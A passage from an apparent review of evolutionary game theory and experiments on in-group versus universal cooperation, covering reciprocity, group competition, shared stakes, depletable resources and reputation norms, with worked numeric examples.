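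Neither lasting state consists mainly of tolerant altruists, who would help their own group and trade with the others. The peaceful agents mostly don't help anybody if it would leave them worse off, and they get on with outsiders because they benefit from the contact.

The war deaths this requires are not obviously unrealistic. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the figure Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. But parochial altruists become rarer as groups get larger or as more people migrate between them, because both make groups more alike and so leave fewer differences for war to select on. In the standard setting, a quarter of each generation migrates. Choi and Bowles also say that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism.

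### Repeated play and group competition

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) doubt that either war or repeated play alone can support cooperation inside a group. In their game, two players each receive 1 unit per round. The first may pass any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount. The second may then pass something back, which also doubles. If both pass everything, each ends the round with 2, and if neither passes anything, each keeps 1. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for how much to give in response to each amount received.

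*Escalating* players give more than they last received, if they can, so two of them reach full cooperation. *De-escalating* players give less than they last received, so two of them fall to zero. Players who show *ambiguous reciprocity* give more than they received when their partner gave little, and less when their partner gave a lot. Most models leave out this last strategy, which is very destructive.

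Some invented numbers show why. Let x be the amount a player last received, and consider four strategies:

| Strategy | Amount given |
|---|---|
| Strict escalator | 0.2 + 0.8x |
| Lenient escalator | 0.6 + 0.4x |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 + 0.4x |
| De-escalator | 0.3x |

1. Escalators who open with a full transfer give each other everything and earn 2 per round, whether they are strict or lenient. Since the two types earn the same, the mix between them drifts at random.
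2. An ambiguous newcomer among strict escalators settles into giving 0.56 and receiving 0.65, before doubling. It earns 1.74, which is less than 2, so it fails. Among lenient escalators it gives 0.64, receives 0.86 and earns 2.07. It spreads.
3. Once ambiguous players are common, they earn 1.50 from each other, while a lenient escalator earns only 1.43 from them.
4. A de-escalator earns 1.58 from ambiguous players, so de-escalators take over in turn. They then earn 1 from each other, and an ambiguous player among them gets just 0.86.

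Each newcomer does better than the residents it displaces, and the population goes from earning 2 to earning 1. Efferson and colleagues find this sequence in their simulations whenever the available strategies include ambiguous ones. Extending relationships from 100 rounds to 1,000 hardly helps, and neither does quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them. The folk theorem isn't wrong about this game, because cooperative equilibria do exist. The trouble is that a finite population wanders away from them. (In the multichannel simulations of Donahue and colleagues, where cooperation lasted better, players could only cooperate or defect in each game, so there was no room for a partial response.)

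Competition between groups alone doesn't do much better. Efferson and colleagues simulate 40 groups of 24 agents and pair the groups up. Sometimes a pair competes, and the richer group is more likely to win. This supports cooperation within groups only if few agents migrate, wealth strongly affects who wins, and migration happens before the game instead of after it. Agents who migrate after playing carry the gains from cooperation to other groups, possibly including the one their old group is about to face. A cooperative group that wins may also later face its own descendants, who are just as cooperative, so its cooperation gives it no edge over them.

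When repeated play and competition between groups operate together, cooperation inside groups often evolves and lasts under conditions where neither mechanism would support it alone. Repeated play makes high cooperation possible, and competition eliminates groups in which ambiguous players have begun to lower earnings. The groups don't have to differ much, as only 4–7% of the variation in strategies lies between them. Efferson and colleagues simulated 50 populations for each of 936 combinations of assumptions. The joint result doesn't require finely tuned settings, though it doesn't appear in every case.

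Towards outsiders, the same agents evolve low opening transfers and de-escalating responses. They lose little by this because they play 100 rounds with a partner from their own group and only one with an outsider. Even full cooperation with the outsider would add only about 1% to what an agent gains from cooperating within its own group. As on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, a refused outsider cannot respond later. The outsider also belongs to a group that the agent's own group may be about to compete with. Giving the outsider 1 unit leaves the agent's group with 1 unit less and the rival group with 2 more, which shifts the difference that decides the contest by 3 units. If the outsider fully reciprocates, both groups gain equally and neither becomes more likely to win.

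Efferson and colleagues emphasize weak selection on how agents treat outsiders more than any advantage from harming the rival. Because these choices matter so little, some responses drift to intermediate values, and the agents end up less harsh than unconditional defectors. The simulations never let outsiders also meet a hundred times, so we can't tell from them what would evolve if they did.

### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

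Efferson and colleagues also had adults from two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once for real money. The groups live about 30 km apart and know of each other, but nobody remembered any fighting between them. Each player received 5 kina, about half of a good day's wage for informal work. The first mover could send any whole number of kina, and the experimenter doubled it. Before learning how much was sent, the second mover said how much to return for each of the six possible amounts. Players knew their partner's group but not who the partner was.

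Of the 73 first movers, 36 were paired with someone from their own group and 37 with someone from the other. The odds of sending a larger amount were about six times as high within the group. Among the 70 second movers, the odds of returning a larger amount were nearly five times as high within the group. Second movers returned more when they had received more, whoever the partner was, but on average they escalated towards insiders and de-escalated towards outsiders. Almost everyone who received nothing from an outsider sent nothing back.

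This combination evolves when simulations include both repeated play and group competition, and neither mechanism reliably predicts it alone. That is decent evidence for the joint model over its two rivals, but much weaker evidence about the human past, because people could learn the same behaviour from their own experience. If they spend their lives trading favours with neighbours and rarely deal with a group 30 km away, they could learn to open generously with neighbours and cautiously with the distant group, even if their ancestors had fought no wars. The experiment covers two groups in one region, and Efferson and colleagues leave open how widely the pattern holds.

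## What happens when members of different groups meet more often?

The agents in these simulations lost very little by refusing to cooperate with outsiders, because they seldom met outsiders or because the outsiders could not respond. Agents should lose more by refusing if they regularly need help from outsiders who know how they have behaved. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, first with a mathematical model and then with an experiment on people.

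### Two pots and a helping stage

The model has two groups of four agents, and each round has two stages. In the first stage, every agent has one unit, which it can keep or put into one of two common pots. A *club good* benefits only the contributor's own group, while a *public good* benefits all eight agents. A unit is worth 2 in total in the club good and 3 in the public good:

| One unit put into | Each member of the contributor's group gets | Each outsider gets |
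|---|---|---|
| **The club good** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **The public good** | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A contributor gives up 1 and gets back at most 0.5, so an agent always earns more in this stage by keeping the unit. The public good creates more value overall, but the contributor's own group gets more from the club good (2 in total, against 1.5). Each agent receives 3 if all eight contribute to the public good, but only 2 if they cooperate parochially and all contribute to their club goods.

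In the second stage, each agent meets another and decides, as the donor in a donation game, whether to help it. The game uses c = 1 and, unless stated otherwise, b = 3. The probability of meeting an insider is p. With closed boundaries (p = 1), agents meet only members of their own group, and with open boundaries (p = 0.5), half of their meetings are with outsiders. Opening the boundaries changes who can reward whom but doesn't change the pots.

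The main version of the model has three strategies:

- **Universal cooperators** contribute to the public good and help other universal cooperators from either group.
- **Parochial cooperators** contribute to their club good and help other parochial cooperators in their own group.
- **Free-riders** contribute nothing and help nobody.

Agents occasionally switch to a random strategy. Otherwise they copy someone from either group, and they are more likely to copy those who earn more.

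### When each kind of cooperation spreads

Members of the same group get the same amount from the pots whether or not they contributed. A contributor is therefore 1 behind a free-rider in its group after the first stage, and can only catch up through help. Suppose a share x of the agents it might meet follow its own strategy. It receives 3 with probability x and loses 1 by helping with the same probability, so it gains 2x on average. Cooperation beats free-riding if 2x > 1, so cooperators spread once they make up more than half of the agents they might meet. In general, the share has to exceed c/(b − c), where b = 3 is the benefit of being helped and c = 1 is the cost of contributing and also of helping. The threshold reaches 100% at b = 2, and Gross and colleagues find that cooperation only begins to emerge when b is above 2.

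With closed boundaries, the 50% threshold applies to either kind of cooperator within its own group. With open boundaries, universal cooperators have to make up half of the whole population. Parochial cooperators do worse, because half of their meetings are with outsiders and never bring them any help. By the model's payoff formula, even a group made up entirely of parochial cooperators then only breaks even with free-riding. (Gross and colleagues write that the 50% threshold within the group still applies to them, which is hard to square with the formula.)

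Parochial cooperators can also beat universal ones. Suppose boundaries are closed, everyone in group A is a universal cooperator, and a share x of group B is parochial.

1. Both groups get the same amount from the public good, so it makes no difference to the comparison.
2. A member of A always meets another universal cooperator and gains 2 from the exchange of help.
3. A parochial member of B gains 2x from help and another 2x from B's club good.
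4. The parochial member earns more if 4x > 2, or in other words if more than half of B is parochial.

The general condition is x > (b − c)/(b − c + 2), where the 2 is the total benefit of a club contribution. Once B passes this point, members of A start to copy B. If B is entirely parochial, its members get 3.5 each from the pots while A's members get 1.5. But B's advantage depends on A continuing to contribute to the public good. After A turns parochial too, everyone gets only 2.

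Opening the boundaries changes which members of B do best. Suppose that B has one universal cooperator and three parochial ones, and A is still entirely universal. With closed boundaries, nobody helps the universal cooperator in B, while each of its parochial neighbours gains 1.33 from help. With open boundaries, it meets someone from A half the time and gains 1 on average, while its neighbours' gain falls to 0.67. It is now the highest earner in its group. In general, universal cooperators earn more than the parochial members of their own group if they outnumber them, counting universal cooperators in both groups. A majority of the whole population is always enough for this. (B's members still earn more than A's, because only B has a club good, so open boundaries weaken the parochial advantage without removing it.)

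Gross and colleagues calculated how common each strategy would be in the long run for 4,641 combinations of p and b. Two values of b show how much the return on helping matters:

| | Closed boundaries | Open boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Help is worth 2.5** | Parochial cooperation | Free-riding |
| **Help is worth 7** | Parochial cooperation | Universal cooperation |

When help is worth only 2.5, opening the boundaries ends the existing cooperation, and no other kind replaces it. The payoff formula suggests why. With closed boundaries, parochial cooperators break even with free-riders once there are three of them in a group of four, and a few chance newcomers can be enough to reach that number. With open boundaries, universal cooperators need to be six out of eight to break even, and parochial cooperators earn less than free-riders even if their whole group is parochial. Gross and colleagues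 suggest this might explain why some groups restrict their members' contact with outsiders.

The mechanism also depends on agents knowing who has helped. Gross and colleagues added agents that contribute but never help. Because these agents gave up nothing to help others, they could displace the cooperators who did help, and free-riders could then move in. Cooperation survived only if helpers could recognise contributors who never helped and refuse to help them.

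### The experiment

Gross and colleagues preregistered an experiment in which 336 people played the same game for 20 rounds in sets of two groups of four, with help worth 3. In half of the sets, people met only insiders in the helping stage, and in the other half they met insiders and outsiders equally often. Before deciding whether to help, participants saw the other person's group and what that person had just done with their unit. From the second round on, they also saw whether the person had helped someone in the previous round. Nobody could directly return a favour, because participants could not recognise individuals from one round to the next and two people could not be each other's helper in the same round.

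Open boundaries raised the estimated probability of universal cooperation from 52% to 73% and lowered that of parochial cooperation from 37% to 20%. They had no detectable effect on free-riding, so the increase in universal cooperation seems to have come mostly from people who would otherwise have contributed to their club good.

The participants' choices about whom to help explain this shift. In both treatments, they helped contributors more often than free-riders. With closed boundaries, they were about equally likely to help universal and parochial cooperators. With open boundaries, the odds of receiving help were a little over twice as high for universal cooperators as for parochial ones. This fits the payoffs, since a participant gains 0.375 from an outsider's contribution to the public good and nothing from an outsider's contribution to their own club good. An insider's club contribution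 is worth 0.5, so people who only meet insiders have no selfish reason to prefer public contributions.

The model predicted behavior less accurately when group boundaries were closed. It predicts that parochial cooperators will dominate in that case, but participants still cooperated universally about half the time. Those who gave more in a separate task cooperated universally more often in both treatments, while generosity was unrelated to parochial cooperation. So some participants evidently cared about outsiders' payoffs, unlike the model's agents. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about agents with exclusionary objectives, because contact with outsiders may work partly by letting people who already want to help everyone reward each other.

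People also move between the two kinds of cooperation when who meets whom stays the same. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2026), studied 171 sets of six people, each divided into two local groups of three. If at least four of the six invested in the global good, everyone earned 2. If at least two members of a local group invested in its good, that group's members earned 2. Adding the local option reduced global investment from 68.1% to 44.7% of choices, and increasing the global payoff to 2.5 raised it to 60.7%. Free-riding stayed between 27% and 32% throughout. Parochial cooperation again drew mainly on people who were willing to contribute to something, and many of them returned to universal cooperation when it paid more.

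All these participants belonged to groups that the experimenters had just created, so the results may not carry over to groups with a history. *Cooperating Beyond Group Boundaries* (Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, 2026) describes planned experiments with about 800 people that will compare groups with no particular identity, groups with newly created identities and groups with real national identities.

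### Choosing whom to meet

Outside the laboratory, people can usually avoid outsiders, so Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025), in *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, let some participants choose whether to meet them. In their study, 366 people played a similar game in sets of two groups of three. Participants could meet only insiders in one treatment and only outsiders in another, while in a third each participant chose between the two in every round. Gross and colleagues expected people with a choice to pick insiders and so cooperate mainly within their groups.

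Participants who could choose whom to meet picked an outsider only 37% of the time, and only 2 of the 120 always did so. But universal cooperation rose over the rounds in this treatment, while it declined among people who could only meet insiders. Participants who sought out outsiders had 84% lower odds of rewarding a club contribution when an outsider made it than when an insider did, and they were more likely to reward outsiders than insiders for contributing to the public good.

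Having a minority of meetings with outsiders was therefore enough to make universal cooperation slightly more profitable than parochial cooperation. Using the choices that participants had made, Gross and colleagues estimate that a consistent universal cooperator would earn 0.3 more per round from help than a consistent parochial cooperator. But a contributor got back 0.5 of its own unit from the club good and 0.3 from the public good, which reduces the advantage to about 0.1 per round. The experiment had no treatment without rewards, so it cannot show whether contact with outsiders raised universal cooperation or confining rewards to insiders lowered it.

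Letting people choose their neighbours can also drive groups apart. In *Social Identity in Network Formation*, Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024) divided 384 students in China into societies of twelve, each with two groups of six based on which of two sets of Bach pieces they preferred. For 25 rounds, participants played a public goods game with their own network of neighbours. Two people became neighbours only if both agreed, and either could end the link. In each round, each pair had either a 30% or an 80% chance of being able to form or end a link.

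The more mobile societies became more segregated, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to become better integrated. Participants tended to drop outsiders when links were easy to change, but when links were hard to change they tended to drop free-riders from either group, perhaps because they feared being stuck with free-riders. Societies that started with links only between insiders remained more segregated to the end.

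"Mobility" means different things in the two experiments. In the one by Gross and colleagues, people with a choice could reach outsiders whose contributions to the public good benefited them, and could reward those outsiders. In the one by Chen and colleagues, nothing benefited both groups as a whole, so an outsider had no more to offer than an insider. Payoffs were also usually highest with five neighbours, and every participant had exactly five fellow insiders, so a person could drop every outsider and still have a network of the best size. If members can easily replace outsiders with insiders, more freedom to change partners gives them more opportunities to exclude outsiders.

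### Many small groups

Universal cooperation emerges most easily when there are only two groups. Gross and colleagues also simulated a population of 128 agents split into 2 to 32 groups, and found that each additional group lowered the share of universal cooperators by 1.2%. In separate simulations with eight groups, enlarging each group from 4 to as many as 64 agents increased universal cooperation, even when group boundaries were fairly closed.

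Chance is probably part of the reason. These populations started with a random mix of strategies, and a small group is more likely than a large one to start with a parochial majority. Most of the simulations also ended within 2,000 steps, once everyone had the same strategy, so they are better evidence of which strategy is likely to establish itself first than of which would last. The one advantage of fragmentation is that small groups can sustain cooperation among their members when the returns on helping are too low to sustain it in a less divided population.

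### Moving between groups

Members may also move between groups, which gradually makes the groups related. *The evolution of intergroup cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2023) models animals that live in patches of three groups each. Some offspring leave for a distant patch, and some of those that stay join one of the two neighbouring groups. Two groups in a patch may then attack the third to free its breeding site. The model assumes that resident groups have a home advantage, so in a mixed patch the victim is always a group of newcomers.

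Under these assumptions, two resident groups can evolve to tolerate each other while attacking the newcomers. This happens most easily when few offspring travel far and attacks usually succeed. Residents are then related to each other but not to the newcomers, and their offspring can use the vacant site.

Local movement determines how far this tolerance goes. If only 10% of the offspring that stay in the patch change groups, neighbouring groups are not closely related. If 60% do, with 40% remaining in their own group and 30% joining each neighbouring group, animals are about as closely related to neighbouring groups as to their own. Selection can then favour joining an attack that may kill the group, as long as its neighbours survive to use the vacant sites. Frequent movement among a few groups can therefore extend cooperation to all of them while they still exclude everyone else.

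This kind of cooperation can undermine itself. As fewer offspring travel far, newcomers become rare and the neighbours gain less from cooperating, so Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that it is always stable. The effect of long-distance movement reverses if a successful attack lets the surviving adults have more offspring. Attacks then evolve more easily when many offspring travel far, because the extra offspring do not stay to compete with their relatives.

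Rodrigues and colleagues connect the model to ants whose colonies span several nests and share food between them, and to bonobos, which sometimes share meat with neighbouring groups. They think the part about kinship applies less to people, since early humans moved over long distances and about a third of their group members were not relatives.

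## What happens when groups share payoffs or a common resource?

The animals in Rodrigues and colleagues' model spared neighbouring groups because they had relatives there and so gained from those groups' survival. An agent can also gain from the success of unrelated outsiders, for example if it owns part of their business or needs them to maintain a forest that both sides use. Neither shared ownership nor a shared forest requires the two sides to meet or like each other.

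### The stake rule

The biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed a general account of such cases in 2005. As Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues explain in *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021), helping pays if **sb > c**, where s is the helper's *stake* in the recipient, meaning how much the helper gains for each unit that the recipient gains. This generalises Hamilton's rule, rb > c, in which r is the genetic relatedness between the two. With b = 3 and c = 1, the stake has to be more than a third:

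| Stake s | What the helper gets back | Net result of helping once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 |

The break-even welfare weight was also one third, but a welfare weight is part of an agent's goal, unlike a stake, which is part of its circumstances. A manufacturer that owns 40% of its supplier but gives the supplier's welfare no weight will still help it for the sake of its own profits, but will have no reason to help after selling the shares.

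Unlike cooperation under the folk theorem, this kind of help doesn't depend on the recipient's response. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) gives the example of animals that rest in the shade of a tree and gain by protecting it, although the tree cannot know that they helped. So if each member of a group has a stake of 0.4 in the outsiders, excluding them is not stable, because a member who starts helping gains 0.2 each time, even if the rest of the group keeps refusing and the outsiders never reciprocate.

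In repeated dealings, even a smaller stake reduces the patience an agent needs. Substituting s = 0.1 for the welfare weight w in the earlier formula, (c − wb)/(b − wc), lowers it from 0.33 to 0.24. A low stake can also justify giving to someone in much greater need, as Aktipis (2015) shows in *Principles of cooperation across systems* by rewriting the rule in terms of the recipient's need relative to the giver's. With a stake of 0.1, helping benefits the giver if the recipient gains more than ten times what the giver gives up, as might happen when a supplier is about to go bankrupt over one unpaid bill.

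It also matters who holds the stake. Suppose five members of a group each own 8% of an outsider's business, which gives the group the same 40% stake as the manufacturer. For every 1 that a member spends on helping, the group gets back 1.2, but that member gets back only 0.24. Exclusion is then costly and stable again, because refusing to help benefits the member but loses the group 0.2.

### How far a stake reaches

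A stake gives an agent a reason to help particular outsiders, up to a limit. The manufacturer that owns 40% of its supplier will spend up to 1.2 to provide it with a benefit of 3, but has no reason to help any other supplier. The same rule can leave members of an agent's own group without help. *Megaponera* ants injured in raids on termite colonies get no help from their colony mates if they are too old, according to *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*.

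The stake also shrinks if the recipient is easy to replace, as it can be in a competitive market. Suppose a group member earns 2 per round by trading with an outsider, and the relationship has a 50% chance of surviving each round, so that it is worth 4. The outsider runs into trouble, and the member can give up 1 to raise the outsider's chance of surviving this round from 50% to 90%. By the formula in Barclay's model, this help is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the member, so even a selfish member should help, whether or not anyone will ever know. But if the member has a probability f of finding an equally good replacement, the help is worth only 1.6 × (1 − f), which is less than 1 once f is above 0.375. If others can see whether the member helps, refusing may also put off the replacement.

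Stakes can also be negative. If two firms compete for the same customers, each may gain when the other does badly. With a stake of −0.5, an agent that pays 1 to destroy 3 of its rival's earnings gets back 1.5. An agent with a welfare weight of zero might therefore still behave as if it were hostile, and changing its goal from hostility to indifference would not stop this behavior.

Stakes are often one-sided, and the other party may not know about them. Barclay and colleagues argue that an agent can reveal its stake by giving more help than would otherwise be worthwhile. In their model one agent may first help another, who then decides whether to trust it. Some invented numbers show how this works:

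1. If the outsider trusts a group member and the member repays the trust, both get 2. If the member betrays the outsider, the member gets 3 and the outsider loses 1. Without trust, both get 0.
2. A member with a stake of 0.4 values repaying at 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 and betraying at 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, so it repays. A member with no stake betrays.
3. Before this, the member can make a gift that costs 3.5 and is worth 5 to the outsider. With no stake, giving and then betraying yields 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so it isn't worth doing. With a stake of 0.4, giving and then repaying yields 2.8 + 2 − 3.5 = 1.3.

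The outsider can therefore trust anyone who makes the gift, even if the two will never meet again. Barclay and colleagues use the model to explain why the best hunters among the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, give away a larger share of their catch than less skilled hunters do.

Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, define *fitness interdependence* as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. They compare it to a Ferris wheel, where people in the same car rise and fall together, people in opposite cars move in opposite directions, and people who are not on the same wheel do not affect each other. Fitness interdependence is harder to measure than shareholdings because it is difficult to trace how a single act changes anyone's survival or reproduction. Aktipis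 and colleagues suggest studying it with mathematical models and simulations, or asking people how closely they think their outcomes are tied to someone else's. Some of them have developed a questionnaire for this.

People are more likely to help someone in need if they think their own outcomes are positively tied to that person's, according to *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. These beliefs can be wrong. Aktipis and colleagues warn that calling strangers "brother", or putting them through extreme rituals together, may give people a false sense of shared fate and lead them to sacrifice themselves. An agent with an exclusionary objective could make the opposite mistake and reject outsiders whose success would have benefited it.

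### Two linked networks

Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation*, found that cooperation does not always keep rising as more agents acquire stakes in each other. They simulated two separate square grids on which each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earns a temptation payoff T slightly above 1, and players earn 0 in all other cases. Each player compares itself with a random neighbour and tends to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour is doing better.

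A fraction ρ of the players on each grid are linked to the player in the same position on the other grid. A linked player counts its own earnings plus α times its counterpart's. It never plays against or copies its counterpart.

Cooperation was highest when about half the players had links (ρ ≈ 0.5), whether the temptation to defect (T) was 1.03, 1.05 or 1.1. The links also had to be strong, although cooperation fell slightly when link strength (α) rose above 0.7 at T = 1.03 and T = 1.05.

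Wang and colleagues attribute the optimum to linked players' influence on their neighbours. When α = 0.5 and T = 1.05, a linked cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4. If its counterpart also earns 4, its total payoff including the link is 6. An unlinked defector can earn at most 4.2, so the players around a linked cooperator tend to copy it, which keeps its earnings high. A linked defector may also do well at first, but when its neighbours copy it, they stop cooperating with it and its earnings from them fall to 0, so the links give lasting influence mainly to cooperators.

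This requires that some players have links and others don't. Nobody stands out if everybody has a link, and if very few do, the linked players are too scattered to influence the whole grid. At high temptation, cooperators died out when ρ was below roughly 0.19, however strong the links were. Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by cutting the rate at which linked players were copied to 5% of normal, and the benefit of linking the grids disappeared. When they did the same to unlinked players instead, the benefit was larger than in the original model.

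When players on one grid could gain from the other grid but not the reverse, cooperation rose slightly, and cooperators died out at the same temptation to defect as on an isolated grid. With links in both directions, cooperators survived at much higher temptations, because clusters of cooperators on each grid raised the earnings of linked players on the other.

The links can also arise without anyone planning them. In a follow-up, *Self-organization towards optimally interdependent networks by means of coevolution* (2014), Wang, Szolnoki and Perc allowed a link only to players who had often passed on their strategy. Under the conditions most favourable to cooperation, about half the players ended up with links. The population split into an influential upper class with links and a lower class without them, with almost nobody in between. Cooperators die out on an isolated grid once T exceeds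 about 1.04, but here they could spread across the whole grid at T = 1.15.

These results are about coupling, not exclusion, since the players do not discriminate by group. Each one cooperates with all of its neighbours or none, and cannot help or refuse anyone on the other grid. A link also differs from the stakes in Roberts's rule because a player cannot increase its counterpart's earnings by helping it. The player receives a bonus that isn't deducted from anyone's payoff. The simulations therefore support a claim about unequal influence within a population, but they don't show that two groups would treat each other better if only half their members had a stake in the other side.

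Whether people respond to networks this way is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of network structure may be weaker in large experiments with people than in theory, or absent. A later review, *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (2015), cites another large experiment that did find these benefits.

### A resource that defection depletes

Two groups may rely on the same resource even if neither owns any part of the other. The news article *Framework provides new tools to systematically build cooperation* (2018), which is about stochastic games, describes lumberjacks who share a forest. The forest stays valuable if they all replant the trees they cut down, but if they only cut, they ruin it and earn less. Restoring it then takes a great deal of cooperation.

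A *stochastic game* represents this as a set of games, where the players' choices in one round help determine which game they play next. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) starts with two donation games that have the same cost c but different benefits, b₁ when the resource is in good condition and a smaller b₂ when it is in poor condition. The players play the b₁ game in the next round only if both cooperated in the current one.

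Take b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1. (At the usual b = 3, cooperation would do well enough without any help from the resource.) Both players use Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which here means cooperating only if their last moves matched. Now suppose one of them defects once and then returns to the strategy:

1. In the round of the defection, it earns 1.8.
2. Their moves did not match, so both defect in the next round and earn 0.
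3. Their moves now match, so both cooperate again. But the resource is still in poor condition, so each earns only 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.
4. Since both cooperated, the resource recovers and they continue as before.

The defector earns 2.0 over the three rounds, whereas it would have earned 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 by cooperating. It would have gained by defecting if either game had simply been repeated:

| | Cooperate in all three rounds | Defect once |
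|---|---|---|
| **Benefit always 1.8** | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Benefit always 1.2** | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Benefit falls from 1.8 to 1.2** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The general condition is 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, which is easier to meet than the usual b ≥ 2c in either game. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2, populations moved quickly towards full cooperation, although neither game produced much cooperation by itself.

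Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, describe this as cooperation evolving even where it is infeasible in each separate game. "Infeasible" needs some qualification, because Hilbe and colleagues mostly assume that players do not discount the future, and the folk theorem then allows cooperation in either game whenever b exceeds c. Forgiving strategies are useful because players sometimes defect by accident, but these strategies punish deliberate defectors lightly, and a depleted resource partly makes up for that. Depletion does not strengthen a threat of permanent defection, because two players who always defect earn 0 in both games.

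### When the resource doesn't rescue cooperation

Whether a changing resource promotes cooperation depends on which behaviour improves it. Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight possible rules for whether two, one or no cooperators lead to the better or the poorer game. Players spent most of their time in the better game under six of the rules, but they cooperated under only two. In both of these, mutual cooperation led to the better game and mutual defection to the poorer one. If the resource also recovers after mutual defection, the condition for cooperation returns to b₁ ≥ 2c, so 1.8 is no longer enough.

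Which game followed a one-sided defection made no difference, because two players using Win-Stay Lose-Shift both defect in the next round and get nothing from either game. This result depends on how players respond to each other. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* reports that, for players on a network, the change of game after a one-sided defection matters a great deal, and more than the change after mutual defection.

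The loss also has to be large enough. With b₁ = 1.4 and b₂ = 1.2, 2b₁ − b₂ is only 1.6, so a single defection still pays. And it has to come soon. In simulations with four players and five possible conditions of the resource, Hilbe and colleagues varied how quickly defection reduced the value of contributing to a common pot:

| Effect of defection on the resource | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| **Immediate** | 90% |
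| **Gradual** | 77% |
| **Delayed** | 68% |
| **None** | 15% |

The last row is the most surprising, because contributions there were always worth as much as in the best condition of the other three. Players had less reason to look after each other's interests when nobody could damage the resource.

Quick recovery of a shared resource does not always help cooperation. When mutual cooperation restored the better game only with some probability, average payoffs were highest at an intermediate probability. If recovery is too easy, a defector loses little by depleting the resource, while if it is very slow, one mistake leaves everyone with a poor resource for a long time.

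The feedback does not sustain cooperation among agents who consider only the present round. If defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating in every state of the resource, cooperators still die out. The players in the worked example cooperated because defecting changed both their partner's next move and the payoff from cooperating.

### Two groups and one forest

The payoffs in Hilbe and colleagues' model, whose players do not belong to groups, can be used to work out what exclusion would do to a shared resource such as a forest. Suppose the members of two groups meet both insiders and outsiders, and the forest stays in good condition only if everyone cooperates with everyone. With b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, universal cooperation earns each member 0.8 per meeting. If both groups exclude each other, meetings with outsiders earn 0, and meetings with insiders earn only 0.2 because the forest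 deteriorates.

Sharing the forest therefore increases the losses from exclusion, but it does not necessarily make exclusion less stable. A single member who begins to help outsiders loses 1 each time and cannot restore the forest alone. If each group instead acted as one agent, like a company with a single purchasing agent, its choice would change the condition of the forest, and the two-player calculation would apply directly. A group whose members decide separately can fail to protect a resource that a single decision-maker with the same interests would protect.

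What the outsiders do to the resource also matters. If they replant, an agent that cares only about its own group has a reason to keep them working in the forest. If they only fell trees, their presence hurts the agent's group, and the agent may do better by fencing them out.

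## How do reputation and monitoring decide who gets cooperation?

In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, people rewarded outsiders whose recent choices they could see on a screen. In a larger population, agents can't see most dealings and have to rely on what others report, which can be enough for cooperation. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* describes *indirect reciprocity* as individuals helping others and receiving help in return from different individuals. For example, a supplier that gives one manufacturer more time to pay may win orders from another that has heard about it. An agent with an exclusionary objective may therefore help an outsider it will never meet again, if potential partners hear about it and approve.

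### Four assessment norms

An *assessment norm* is the rule by which observers call an action good or bad and so set the actor's reputation. Most models allow only two reputations, good and bad. *Discriminators* help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, list the four norms that researchers use most. Under all four, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They differ over bad recipients:

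| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | bad | good |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad |

Under image scoring, discriminators discourage free-riding by refusing to help recipients with bad reputations, but each refusal gives them a bad reputation too. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, calculate that only half of a population of discriminators then has a good reputation, and that agents who help everybody can displace them. Shunning is even harsher because anyone who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, whether or not they help.

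Simple standing and stern judging avoid this problem because a discriminator can refuse a bad recipient and keep a good reputation. Both belong to the "leading eight", a set of norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found by searching all the simple possibilities. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each of the eight can maintain full cooperation and keep out free-riders. Stern judging also won when norms competed in the simulations of *Stern-Judging*. The paper attributes this success to every encounter having one good move and one bad move. An agent with a bad reputation can therefore always repair it in a single move.

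Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone has the same information and draws the same conclusion about each agent's reputation. This is a strong assumption for a population divided into groups.

### One reputation for a whole group

People often know the members of their own group as individuals but see outsiders as much alike. Naoki Masuda's *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* models this tendency in a population where no pair meets twice. A donor knows the individual reputation of a recipient from their own group, but knows an outsider only by the reputation, good or bad, that the outsider's whole group shares.

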